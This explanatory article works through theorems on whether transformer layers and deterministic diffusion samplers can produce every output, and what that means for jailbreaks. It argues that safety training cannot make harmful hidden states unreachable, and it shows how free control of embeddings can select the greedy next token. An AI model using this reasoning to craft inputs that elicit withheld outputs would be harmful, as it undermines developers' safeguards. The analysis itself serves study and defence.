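# Can every output be produced by some input? Invertibility of transformers and deterministic diffusion samplers, and what it means for attacks and defences

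## The question and the mathematics it needs

A trained neural network is a function. Once training has set its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), the network turns each input into an output by a fixed series of arithmetic operations. Most research on such networks studies what they do with the inputs they normally receive. One can also ask whether, for any given output, there is an input that produces it.

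The question matters for safety because developers train their models to withhold certain outputs, and users keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that produce those outputs anyway. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) claim that several common designs can produce every output vector, for almost any weights. These designs include GPT-style language models fed arbitrary vectors and diffusion image generators whose sampling adds no randomness. If the claim is right, safety training can change which input leads these models to a harmful output vector, but it cannot make that vector unreachable. The claim does not settle whether anyone can find that input or get it into a deployed product.

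### Surjective and injective functions

A vending machine with three buttons and two drinks is a function from buttons to drinks. In this example, button 1 gives tea, and buttons 2 and 3 both give coffee. A *pre-image* of an output is an input that produces it, so tea has one pre-image and coffee has two. A function is *surjective* when every point of its output space has at least one pre-image, so this machine is surjective. A function is *injective* when no two inputs give the same output. The machine is not injective, because buttons 2 and 3 give the same drink.

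Now suppose a machine has two buttons and three drinks in its window. Button 1 gives tea, button 2 gives coffee, and no button gives cocoa. This machine is injective but not surjective. If the owner removes the cocoa from the window, the machine becomes surjective, even though its buttons work as before. So the claim that a model can produce "every output" has no definite meaning until we specify what counts as an output.

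Each property has its own kind of inverse. A *right inverse* is a rule that picks, for each output, some input that produces it, and it exists when the function is surjective. The three-button machine has two right inverses. Both send tea to button 1, but one sends coffee to button 2 and the other sends it to button 3. A *left inverse* is a rule that recovers the original input from its output, and it exists when the function is injective. The cocoa machine has a left inverse, which sends tea to button 1 and coffee to button 2. The three-button machine has none, because coffee could have come from either button 2 or button 3. An attacker who wants a particular output needs only a right inverse, because any input that produces the output will do. An eavesdropper who has obtained a model's internal state and wants to know what the user typed needs a left inverse.

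When Jiang and Haghtalab write that networks "admit inverse mappings for arbitrary outputs", they mean right inverses, which need not be unique or easy to compute. A four-digit combination lock is a function from 10,000 combinations to two outcomes, open and shut. It is surjective as long as one combination opens it, but knowing this does not help a thief find that combination.

Researchers use "invertible" for different properties. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, separates three meanings. In the strict sense, which Jiang and Haghtalab use, an invertible function is both injective and surjective. In a looser sense, a model is invertible if it gives a different output for each input in some finite collection, which Badger thinks nearly every current model does. In the third sense, it must be possible to find the inverse with a feasible amount of computing,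 which Badger sets at about 24 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, mean that a model has a left inverse, so different prompts lead to different internal states and those states determine the prompt. Their theorem does not establish whether every output has an input. Even if a model is surjective, people may be unable to recover a prompt from its output.

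### A language model as a chain of functions

A GPT-style transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The two models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) share a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The model then looks up each token in a learned table and replaces it with a vector, the token's *embedding*. In the gpt-oss models this vector has 2,880 entries. GPT-2 also adds a second learned vector that encodes the token's position. A prompt of n tokens is now n vectors of d numbers each, and everything up to the last step is arithmetic on these vectors.

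The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, 36 of them in the larger gpt-oss model. Each block has two parts. *Attention* is the only part that mixes positions: at each position it computes a weighted average of vectors derived from that position and the earlier ones, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple curved function to every entry and multiplies by another matrix. If x stands for the vectors that enter a block, the block computes

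c = x + Attention(LN(x))

y = c + MLP(LN(c))

and passes y on. LN is layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which acts on one vector at a time:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is the mean of the vector's d entries and σ² is their variance. The learned vectors γ and β rescale and shift each entry, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a small constant, about 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. Jiang and Haghtalab leave ε out of their formula and note that their proofs do not depend on it. The vector (1, 3) has mean 2 and variance 1, so with γ set to ones, β to zeros and ε ignored, LN turns it into (−1, 1). It also turns (10, 30) into (−1, 1), so LayerNorm is not injective. It discards the overall size of its input, but the block still has that size available because it adds the unnormalised x back in.

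A layer of the form x + f(LN(x)) is a *pre-normalised residual block*. "Residual" refers to adding x back, and "pre-normalised" to normalising before f is applied. The original transformer of 2017 used the other order, LN(x + f(x)). According to *Hierarchical Shift Mixing* (2026), GPT-2 moved the normalisation to the input side and added one more LayerNorm at the end. OpenAI kept that placement for gpt-oss. Many newer models replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, a simpler variant that skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root-mean-square of the entries. These include the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and also the gpt-oss models.

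A *hidden state* is the vector at one position after a given layer. After the last block, the model normalises the final hidden state once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. "Output" could therefore mean the last hidden states, the scores or the finished text. The surjectivity theorem concerns the hidden states, so the function it describes maps n vectors of d numbers to n vectors of the same size.

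The context and the weights completely determine a language model's scores, and chance enters only when the software samples a token from the resulting probabilities, as Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in a weak sense the model can produce any text by chance. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, and nearly all of them are extremely unlikely to be sampled. Jiang and Haghtalab leave out sampling and treat the network as a deterministic function.

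### A diffusion model as a function from noise to image

Diffusion models generate images, and increasingly video, audio and robot movements, by removing noise. During training, developers add random noise to real images in small steps and teach a network to estimate what they added. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until an image remains. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in three colours is a vector of about 3.1 million numbers. If the model works directly on pixels, the starting noise is a vector of the same length.

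Early samplers injected fresh random noise at every step, so the same starting point could end in different images. A *deterministic sampler* adds none after the start. In Jiang and Haghtalab's notation the network supplies a velocity v(x, t), the direction and speed in which the current vector x should move at time t, with t running from 0 (noise) to 1 (image). The exact path solves the differential equation dx/dt = v(x, t). In practice the software takes a finite number of short straight steps, a scheme known as an Euler solver:

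x(next) = x(now) + (length of the time step) × v(x(now), t)

Aboulalaâ explains that DDIM, a widely used sampler, is also a step-by-step version of such an equation. If the sampler is deterministic and any text prompt is held fixed, the starting noise alone determines the result. The procedure is then a function from noise vectors to image vectors, and each step has the familiar form of the old vector plus something the network computed from it.

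Many systems, including Stable Diffusion, run this process on a compressed representation called a latent, and a separate decoder network expands the final latent into pixels. In these systems the sampler maps noise to latents. Even if it can produce every latent, the whole system can produce every picture only if the decoder is also surjective.

### Four input spaces

The phrase "some input" is as ambiguous as "every output". Research on this question considers four kinds of input, and a result about one kind often fails for another.

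| Input space | What one input is | Extent | Who normally sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token prompts | A sequence of vocabulary entries | Finite, given a maximum length | The user, by typing |
| Free embeddings | Any list of vectors, one per position | Continuous | Nobody; the model looks its vectors up in the table |
| Starting noise | A vector of the same size as the sampler's output | Continuous | A random number generator |
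| Sensor readings | Camera images and other measurements | Continuous, within what the sensors can register | The robot's surroundings |

Token prompts and free embeddings are easy to confuse because both enter a language model at the same place. At a single position, the gpt-oss vocabulary supplies 201,088 points in a 2,880-dimensional space, and no other vector in that space corresponds to a token. Finitely many prompts cannot produce a continuum of output vectors, so a transformer is not surjective onto its hidden states when its input is typed text. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their language-model results assume direct control over the embeddings, which users don't usually have.

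Feeding in a free embedding requires running the model with one's own code. This normally takes *white-box access*, which means having the model's weights and therefore being able to compute its gradients (how the output shifts when each input number shifts slightly) and read its internal states. A person with *black-box access* can only send prompts and read replies. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as gpt-oss has white-box access, and OpenAI points out that it cannot revoke that access after release. Similarly, a person running an image model on their own machine can choose the starting noise freely, while a hosted service usually draws the noise without showing it to the customer.

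Sensor readings differ from the other three because they come from the physical world. Jiang and Haghtalab's example is a transformer that controls a walking humanoid robot. At each step it takes in the latest observations and its earlier observations and actions, then outputs the next action. Someone who could arrange what the sensors pick up would not need to touch the software to steer the robot.

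### Why "almost always" is the standard

If every weight in a plain MLP is zero, the network returns the same output for every input. For most designs, we therefore can't expect to prove that the network can produce every output under all possible weight settings. Finding one setting that allows this is also uninformative, because training might never reach it.

Jiang and Haghtalab use a standard in between. They call a design *almost always surjective* if, for all weight settings except a set of zero volume, the function reaches all outputs except a set of zero volume. The simplest example is f(x) = wx, with a single weight w. If w is zero, every input gives zero. For any other w, however small, the input y/w produces the output y. The function therefore fails only at w = 0, a single point on the number line, which has zero length. Similarly, an attention layer whose value matrix (one of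 its learned matrices) flattens space into fewer dimensions cannot produce vectors outside the flattened region, but such matrices make up a set of zero volume among all matrices.

By itself, the definition allows exceptions among outputs, so the one output somebody cares about could be one that no input produces. It therefore matters whether a given theorem uses that exception or covers every output.

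Jiang and Haghtalab argue informally that training avoids the bad weight settings because its random elements make the final weights resemble a draw from a spread-out distribution, which has no chance of hitting a set with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues prove a version of this for models that start from random weights, have smooth components, and are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Each update can stretch or bend the space of weights but cannot squash a region that has volume into one that has none, apart from exceptions that themselves have zero volume. The probability of landing in a given zero-volume set is therefore still zero after any finite number of steps.

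The proof is about an idealised procedure. In practice, developers commonly train language models with adaptive methods such as Adam rather than plain gradient descent, and computers store weights with limited precision. OpenAI keeps most of the gpt-oss weights at 4.25 bits each, so those weights can take only a small number of values, and any finite set of points has zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues list such rounding among the design choices that can break injectivity by making two prompts collide.

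Zero volume is also a poor guide to how hard an output is to reach. The function wx is surjective when w = 0.001, but reaching the output 5 takes an input of 5,000. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge the same effect in large networks, where training tends to produce matrices that nearly flatten some directions. Outputs in those directions still have pre-images, but these may be enormous or unlike anything the model received in training.

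## Why transformer layers can produce every output vector

Each block of a GPT-style transformer contains two layers of the form g(x) = x + f(LN(x)), where f is attention in one and an MLP in the other. Theorem 3.1 of Jiang and Haghtalab states that any layer of this form acting on a single vector of d numbers is surjective if f is continuous, meaning that its output never jumps when its input changes slightly. Roughly speaking, normalisation limits how far the layer can move any vector. A continuous function that moves every point by a limited amount has every point in the space as an output.

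### The proof for a single vector

For any target vector y, we need an x for which x + f(LN(x)) = y. We write ‖x‖ for the length of x.

1. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, which leaves a vector of length at most √d. After multiplication by γ and addition of β, the length is at most √d‖γ‖ + ‖β‖. This limit is the same for every x.
2. The vectors within that limit form a closed ball, and a continuous function cannot grow without limit on a closed ball. So there is a number M such that f(LN(x)) is never longer than M.
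3. The equation we want to solve can be rearranged as x = y − f(LN(x)). Call the right-hand side F(x). A pre-image of y is then the same thing as a *fixed point* of F, meaning a vector that F sends to itself.
4. F(x) is never longer than ‖y‖ + M. So F sends every vector in the ball of radius R = ‖y‖ + M + 1 to a vector in the same ball.
5. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous function from a ball into itself has at least one fixed point. F therefore has a fixed point x*, and g(x*) = y.

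*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes the first step, LayerNorm, geometrically as putting every vector on an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere. If a vector has 2,880 entries, γ is all ones and β is all zeros, the normalised vector is never longer than √2880, or about 53.7. When f is attention, M is at most this LayerNorm limit times the largest factor by which the value matrix V stretches a vector. This holds for text of any length, because attention takes a weighted average of normalised vectors multiplied by V, and an average cannot be longer than the longest vector in it.

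Brouwer's theorem is easy to see in one dimension, where a ball is an interval from −R to R. The graph of F starts on or above the diagonal line where output equals input and ends on or below it, so an unbroken graph must meet the diagonal. In higher dimensions the proof requires topology. The theorem fails on a region with a hole, such as a ring, where a rotation moves every point, and on an infinite line, where the function x + 1 does the same. The proof for transformer layers therefore first has to show that F maps a ball into itself.

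The third step also shows where to look for a pre-image. For a single layer of this type, x* = y − f(LN(x*)), so x* lies within distance M of the target y, though M may be large in a trained network.

Step 5 needs F to be continuous, so the small constant ε in LayerNorm matters, contrary to Jiang and Haghtalab's remark. Suppose f doubles its input, γ is all ones and β is all zeros. Without ε, if the entries of x have standard deviation σ, the entries of g(x) have standard deviation σ + 2, so no input produces a vector whose entries have a standard deviation below 2. With ε, the output's standard deviation is σ + 2σ/√(σ² + ε), which rises smoothly from zero, so values below 2 can be reached. Real implementations include ε, so the theorem applies to them. *Measure Neural Mappings* (2026) also assumes that ε is above zero when it proves that pre-normalised attention layers respond stably to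 changes in their input.

### A layer that acts on one number

The function

g(x) = x − 3x/√(x² + 1)

is a pre-normalised residual layer in miniature. The fraction x/√(x² + 1) is RMSNorm applied to one number with ε set to 1, and f multiplies the result by −3. (LayerNorm would subtract the number from itself and always return the same value.) The fraction stays between −1 and 1, so M is 3.

To reach the output 5, we look for a fixed point of F(x) = 5 + 3x/√(x² + 1). F always takes values between 2 and 8, so it maps the interval from −9 to 9 into itself. Its fixed point is near 7.98. In this case we can find it by applying F repeatedly. Starting from 0, the values are 5, then about 7.94, then about 7.98.

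The output 0 has three pre-images, 0, √8 and −√8 (about ±2.83). At ±√8, the square root equals 3 and the two terms of g cancel. Every output strictly between about −1.12 and 1.12 has three pre-images, and outputs further from zero have one. The function is therefore surjective but not injective.

If we replace the 3 with 0.5, the slope of g is at least 0.5 everywhere, so g is both surjective and injective. *Globally injective and bijective neural operators* (Furuya, Puthawala and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that a layer of the form x + K(x) is both surjective and injective if K is a contraction, which means that K shrinks the distance between any two inputs by at least some fixed factor. Repeatedly applying F then converges to the only pre-image from any starting point.

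Brouwer's theorem provides no such method. If the minus sign in the example is changed to a plus, so that g(x) = x + 3x/√(x² + 1), the only pre-image of the output 0 is 0. But applying F repeatedly for this output, starting from 1, gives −2.12, 2.71, −2.81 and so on. The values end up alternating between about 2.83 and −2.83 instead of approaching 0.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that a pre-normalised MLP layer with randomly drawn weights will, with probability 1, give a different output for each input in any countable set fixed in advance. This is compatible with the three pre-images because the inputs are chosen before the weights are drawn. In the one-number example, the inputs 0 and √8 collide only because the coefficient is exactly 3. Any given pair of inputs collides for at most one coefficient, so a random coefficient has probability 0 of causing a collision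 within a list fixed in advance. Token prompts form such a list, but free embeddings fill a continuum, where collisions can always be found if the layer folds back on itself.

### Sequences, stacks and training

A transformer layer acts on n vectors at once, and attention mixes them. The proof of Theorem 3.2 therefore joins the n vectors end to end into one vector of nd numbers. LayerNorm limits the length of each vector, and so the length of the combined vector. The rest of the proof is unchanged, except that the ball now has nd dimensions. The proof works however f mixes the positions, as long as f is continuous.

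Stacking the layers preserves surjectivity. If the last layer can produce y from some vector c, and the layer before it can produce c from some vector x, then the two together produce y from x. In a model with 36 blocks, we can repeat this argument through all 72 layers, back to the embeddings. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that a stack of GPT blocks can produce every sequence of hidden states. The claim does not cover the model's final normalisation. It also assumes that someone can choose the input vector at every position, which is not true when the model generates text, because it then takes its own outputs as further inputs.

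The proof of Theorem 3.1 holds for every weight setting and every output vector, without the zero-volume exceptions that "almost always surjective" permits. It therefore applies to trained models whether or not training resembles a random draw. Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests changes f, and therefore the limit M and the location of the pre-image, but every target vector still has a pre-image as long as the layers keep this form. The same is true if the weights are rounded, although a computer that also rounds its intermediate results can only approximate most targets.

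Because the theorem is so general, it gives no information about what a model can do. If all the weights in f are zero, the layer returns its input unchanged, so it is surjective. An untrained network with random weights is surjective too. Jiang and Haghtalab intend this, because they want to treat whether an attacker can elicit an output as a separate question from whether the model has dangerous knowledge.

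### A more general lemma, and newer designs it does not cover

The proof extends to a slightly larger class of layers, a statement that Jiang and Haghtalab do not make themselves. Suppose A is an invertible matrix and B is a continuous function whose output is never longer than M. Then Ax + B(x) is surjective. To see this, rewrite Ax + B(x) = y as

x = A⁻¹(y − B(x)).

The right-hand side is never longer than ‖A⁻¹‖(‖y‖ + M), where ‖A⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which A⁻¹ stretches a vector. As a function of x, it therefore maps the ball of that radius into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Theorem 3.1 is the case where A is the identity. The extension is useful for layers that rescale x before adding to it, and for many diffusion samplers, whose steps do the same.

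All the conditions are necessary. If A flattens some direction, only B can move the output in that direction, and by at most M. If B is unbounded, it can cancel x or reverse it. For example, x − 2·max(x, 0) equals −|x|, which is never positive. This function is a residual connection around a tiny ReLU network without normalisation, so a residual connection alone does not make a layer surjective.

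Mathematicians proved results of this kind before anyone applied them to jailbreaks. The 2023 work on neural operators, which are networks whose inputs and outputs are functions rather than lists of numbers, contains an infinite-dimensional version of the lemma with a weaker condition on how B may grow. Furuya, Puthawala and colleagues (2024), in *Can neural operators always be continuously discretized?*, also proved surjectivity for layers that add a bounded nonlinear term to their input. Jiang and Haghtalab's contribution was to notice that ordinary transformers meet the condition. Developers normalise each layer's input to keep training stable, which also provides the bound that the proof needs.

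Some recent models no longer use a plain residual connection. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, replaces the single vector x with several parallel vectors, for example four. At each layer the model mixes these vectors using a matrix whose entries are non-negative and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. *Motif 3* (2026), another language model's technical report, describes a modified version of the same scheme. The lemma would cover a fixed, invertible mixing matrix, but the model computes the matrix afresh from each input, and some permitted matrices are not invertible. For example, a matrix with 1/4 in every entry replaces each of the four vectors with their average. Non-invertible matrices have zero volume among the permitted ones, but the matrix takes a whole range of values as the input varies, and some of those may be non-invertible.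 These models might still be surjective, but proving it would take a different argument.

Mixture-of-experts models break the continuity condition instead. Their MLPs consist of many smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each input vector and uses only the k with the highest scores. When the experts ranked k and k + 1 are nearly tied, a tiny change to the input can swap one for the other and make the output jump, as Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. The set of inputs with exact ties has zero volume, but Brouwer's theorem requires continuity everywhere, so it does not apply.

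A layer with a jump may or may not be surjective. Suppose the router chooses between two experts according to the sign of a single number x. If the expert for positive inputs adds 3 and the expert for negative inputs subtracts 3, the layer never produces an output between −3 and 3. If we swap the two experts, the layer produces every output, some of them from two different inputs.

Many current language models, including gpt-oss, use mixture-of-experts designs, which Theorem 3.1 does not cover as it stands. The theorem would cover versions with continuous routing. *ReMoE* (2024) makes routing continuous by replacing the top-k choice with a ReLU, so that an expert's contribution fades to zero before the expert switches off. Tran Huu and colleagues instead blend in the nearly tied experts close to each boundary, which also improved performance in their experiments.

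### Layers without a normalised residual connection

Jiang and Haghtalab also examine several layers on their own. Their results depend heavily on the design.

| Layer | Surjective? | Scope of the result |
|---|---|---|
| x + f(LN(x)), f continuous, ε above zero | Yes | Every weight setting and every output |
| Two-layer MLP with ReLU or GeLU | Not almost always | Outputs are missing for a set of weights with positive volume |
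| Softmax attention alone | Not almost always | Outputs are missing for a set of weights with positive volume |
| Retention, a linear attention | Almost always | Exceptions of zero volume among weights and outputs |
| Post-LayerNorm, LN(x + f(x)) | Not onto all vectors | For one kind of MLP, almost always reaches all of its normalised set if ε is zero |

A two-layer MLP computes W₂ReLU(W₁x + λ₁) + λ₂, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices, λ₁ and λ₂ are learned vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If every weight in the first row of W₂ is positive, the first entry of the output is a sum of non-negative terms plus the first entry of λ₂. It can never fall below that entry of λ₂, so the MLP cannot produce every output vector. Small changes to the weights leave them positive, so the parameter settings with this defect have positive volume, which proves Theorem B.1. The same argument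 proves Theorem B.2 for GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that never drops below about −0.17, so the lower bound on the output is only a little lower.

A set of weight settings can have positive volume and still be a tiny share of all possible settings. If each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all 3,000 weights in a given row are positive is about 1 in 10^903. Other weight settings can fail for other reasons, and Jiang and Haghtalab do not estimate how common failure is. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee for plain MLPs but do not show that a typical trained MLP misses any outputs.

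Whether an MLP can produce every output vector depends heavily on whether its activation function has a lower bound. LeakyReLU has none, because it multiplies negative numbers by a small positive factor α, so its output can be as negative as one likes. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a two-layer MLP with LeakyReLU is surjective if its weight matrices W₁ and W₂ make W₂DW₁ invertible for every diagonal matrix D with entries between α and 1. These matrices D cover every way LeakyReLU can scale the hidden numbers.

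A layer can map different inputs to the same output and still be unable to produce some outputs. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* that the inputs leading to a given output of a ReLU layer form a single point, a bounded region or an unbounded one, depending on the output. In one trained network, an image of the digit 3 and altered versions that looked like a 6 and a 4 produced identical values in all 100 neurons of the first layer. Because it applies ReLU, that layer also cannot produce negative values.

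**Softmax attention.** Two positions and one number per position are enough to show how attention can fail. Set V and K to 1 and Q to −1, and call the inputs a₁ and a₂ and the outputs b₁ and b₂. The first position can attend only to itself, so b₁ = a₁. If we want b₁ to be 0, a₁ must be 0. The second output is then

b₂ = a₂/(1 + exp(a₂²)).

This never exceeds about 0.28, so no input produces the pair (0, 1). When a₂ is large, the attention weight on it shrinks faster than a₂ grows, so a₂ contributes little to the output.

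The proof of Theorem 3.5 extends this to vectors of any size. It uses weights for which V is invertible and a large vector's attention score with itself is always strongly negative. If the first output stays within some ball, the second must also stay within a ball, so no input produces any of the output pairs in some set of positive volume. This remains true after a small change to the weights. Adding normalisation and a residual connection around the same attention layer makes it surjective, because its second output is then a₂ plus a bounded average, and a₂ can be any vector.

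**Linear attention.** Some designs drop the softmax so that the model can process long texts more cheaply. Retention, the simplest of them, computes

b_i = Σ (a_jᵀKᵀQa_i) V a_j, summed over positions j from 1 to i.

By Theorem 3.4, Retention is almost always surjective even without normalisation or a residual connection. In the proof, we find the inputs one token at a time. The first output depends only on a₁, so we solve for a₁, hold it fixed, solve for a₂ and continue. With one number per position and K, Q and V all equal to 1, the first two outputs are b₁ = a₁³ and b₂ = a₁²a₂ + a₂³. To produce the outputs 8 and 5, we take a₁ = 2, which leaves 4a₂ + a₂³ = 5, so a₂ = 1.

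For vectors, there is a formula for the first token. Let w be V⁻¹b₁. Then a₁ is w divided by the cube root of wᵀKᵀQw. The formula fails if V is not invertible or if wᵀKᵀQw is zero, and this is where the theorem needs the zero-volume exceptions in the definition. Every later token leads to an equation of the form

Mx + (xᵀNx)x = y,

where x is V times the unknown token, N depends on the weights and the matrix M depends on the tokens already found as well.

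To solve it, Jiang and Haghtalab use the *Brouwer degree*, a signed count of the pre-images of a target inside a ball. A pre-image counts as +1 if the function preserves orientation there and −1 if it reverses it. In one dimension, this means +1 where the graph rises and −1 where it falls. The function x − 3x/√(x² + 1) rises at ±2.83 and falls at 0, so the three pre-images of 0 give a degree of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The output 5 has one pre-image, where the function rises, so the degree is again 1. If we gradually deform the function or move the target, pre-images can appear or vanish only in pairs with opposite signs, so the degree stays the same unless a pre-image crosses the edge of the ball. If the degree is not zero, the target has at least one pre-image in the ball.

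A degree argument gives a second proof of Theorem 3.1. The identity function has degree 1, and gradually adding f(LN(x)) to it cannot change the degree, because the bound M keeps the pre-images inside a large enough ball. In the Retention equation, the left-hand side changes sign when x does. The non-zero pre-images of the target 0 therefore come in pairs, x and −x, with the same sign, so they contribute an even number to the degree. The pre-image x = 0 contributes +1 or −1 when M is invertible, so the total is odd and cannot be zero. The degree stays the same as the target moves from 0 to y, provided that the function is *proper*, meaning that very long inputs always give very long outputs.

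The published argument for properness has a gap. It allows M to be non-invertible, but it assumes that M typically sends only one direction to zero. At the second token, M has rank one, so it sends all but one independent direction to zero. For example, in three dimensions, let M keep the first entry of x and set the others to zero, and let xᵀNx be x₁² + x₂² − x₃². The left-hand side then sends every multiple of (0, 1, 1) to zero, so it is not proper.

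The theorem still holds, by a more elementary route. Write t for xᵀNx. In this example the equation gives x₁ = y₁/(1 + t), x₂ = y₂/t and x₃ = y₃/t. Substituting these into the definition of t gives

t³(1 + t)² = y₁²t² + (y₂² − y₃²)(1 + t)².

This polynomial equation has degree five, and every polynomial of odd degree has a real root. The root gives a valid x unless t is 0 or −1, which can happen only if y₂² = y₃² or y₁ = 0. Those targets have zero volume. The same substitution gives an equation of odd degree for any M, so Retention is still surjective outside a set of targets with zero volume.

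A **post-LayerNorm** layer, LN(x + f(x)), as in the original transformer, cannot produce every vector because its outputs all lie in LayerNorm's range. If ε is zero, γ is all ones and β is all zeros, a layer on two numbers can produce only (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the outputs of a layer on three numbers lie on a circle. The proof of Theorem 3.1 also fails at an earlier step, because f receives the raw x. *Measure Neural Mappings* notes that attention comes before normalisation in such a block, so the first layer may receive inputs of any size.

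Theorem 3.3 proves that the layer almost always reaches all of its normalised set when f is a GeLU MLP without bias terms whose hidden layers all have width d. Close to zero, x + f(x) behaves like multiplication by a matrix that is invertible for almost all weights. Inputs in a small region around zero therefore give values of x + f(x) that point in every direction. Without ε, LayerNorm's output does not depend on the size of its input, so these small vectors are enough to reach the whole normalised set.

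Here ε has the opposite effect to the one in Theorem 3.1. With ε above zero, LayerNorm shrinks tiny vectors towards β, and even a huge vector falls slightly short of the normalised set. Theorem 3.3 therefore applies to the idealised formula, not to the code developers run. We also can't extend the result to stacked blocks as before, because the second block receives only normalised vectors and the theorem assumes that the input can be any vector. Jiang and Haghtalab leave that case to future work.

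### Would a non-surjective design be safer?

Jiang and Haghtalab warn that choosing a non-surjective design, which cannot produce some output vectors, need not make a model safer. The model might still produce many or all of the harmful outputs, and the outputs it cannot produce might be harmless.

In this section's counterexamples, the attention layer cannot produce the pair (0, 1) because of the signs of three weights, and the MLP with positive weights in one row cannot produce vectors in which one number is below a fixed minimum. Neither gap in the possible outputs depends on what a vector leads the model to write. To turn such a gap into a safety guarantee, a developer would have to identify every hidden state that leads to harmful text and show that all of them fall inside the gap. Ruling out a few points, or even most of a region, would not be enough, because whole regions of hidden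 states lead to the same next token.

Deployed language models already cannot produce some vectors. Typed prompts can reach only finitely many hidden states, and the final normalisation in GPT-2 confines its vectors to a limited set. Users still find jailbreaks for models with both restrictions.

A restricted range can provide protection when harmful outputs can be identified from their numbers alone. If the last layer of a robot's controller caps the speed of a motor, no input can make the controller command a higher speed, whatever the other layers compute. The developer can check that guarantee without knowing the weights. But it covers only speed, and a robot arm can also injure someone while moving slowly.

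## From output vectors to text

By Theorem 3.1, someone who can set the embedding at every position to any vector can produce any sequence of final hidden states. But an ordinary user types a prompt and reads text. To apply the theorem to text, we need to know which hidden states select which tokens, what changes when the model's output becomes part of its input, and how many texts typed prompts can produce.

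### Choosing the next token

Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the token with the highest score. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that surjectivity lets someone decide which token that is. Let b be the hidden state at the last position after the last block, and let h_i be the row of the output matrix that belongs to token i. In their account, token i's score is the inner product b·h_i, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The blocks can produce any b, so they can produce b = λh_i for any positive number λ. Token i then scores λ(h_i·h_i), and any other token j scores λ(h_i·h_j). If

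h_i·h_i > h_i·h_j for every other token j,

then token i is the greedy choice. This holds for every positive λ, and as λ grows, the token's probability approaches 1.

The condition can fail if another token's vector is longer and points in a similar direction. Suppose one token has the vector (1, 0) and another has (2, 1). If b is the first token's own vector, (1, 0), the first token scores 1 and the second scores 2. The first token can still win with a different b. If b = (0, −1), it scores 0 and the second scores −1. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

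### What the final normalisation changes

This argument leaves out GPT-2's final LayerNorm, which discards the size of b, as the formula in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) shows. Apart from the small effect of ε, b and 1,000b therefore give the same scores, and raising λ does not change them.

Three tokens with two-entry vectors show the difference: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). Without a final normalisation, b = (10, 0) gives the scores 10, 0 and −10, and A has a probability of about 99.995%. A final RMSNorm turns both (10, 0) and (1,000, 0) into (√2, 0), so the scores are about 1.41, 0 and −1.41 in either case. A is still the greedy choice, but its probability stays at about 77% however much b is scaled up.

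We can restate the condition for a model with a final LayerNorm. Let u be the normalised vector before the model applies γ and β, so u has mean zero and length √d. Token i can be the greedy choice if there is some u of this kind for which

h_i·(γ ⊙ u + β) > h_j·(γ ⊙ u + β) for every other token j.

Surjectivity then provides a hidden state that normalises to u, or to a vector as close to u as we like. The inequality is strict, so it still holds when the error is small enough.

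The term h_i·β is a fixed bonus or penalty for token i, whatever the prompt. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* notes that tokens with more negative values tend to have lower probabilities. A long enough b could outweigh any such penalty, but a final normalisation limits b's length, so the penalty can rule a token out. If β = (−3, 0) in the three-token example, A's score is at most √2 − 3, or about −1.6. The vectors of A, B and C add up to zero, so their scores do too, and B or C must always have a positive score. A can therefore never be the greedy choice, although it satisfies Jiang and Haghtalab's original condition.

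Most models have some restriction of this kind. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, explain that normalisation puts the vectors on a sphere, which γ, β and the output matrix then stretch, rotate and shift. The scores therefore lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse or, strictly, slightly inside it because of ε. LayerNorm also removes one dimension when it subtracts the mean. Hidden states in Pythia-1B, an open research model, have 2,048 entries, but only 2,047 directions affect its 50,304 scores (*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, 2026).

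Even a model that can produce every hidden state can therefore produce almost none of the possible lists of scores. The larger gpt-oss model computes 201,088 scores from 2,880 numbers, so the lists it can produce have zero volume among all lists of that length. Each model's outputs lie on an ellipse specific to that model. When Finlayson and colleagues compared outputs from four open-weight models, the distance to the ellipse always identified the source, by a margin of several orders of magnitude. But greedy decoding uses only the highest score, and a model with this limit may still be able to give each token the highest score.

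### Tokens that can never come first

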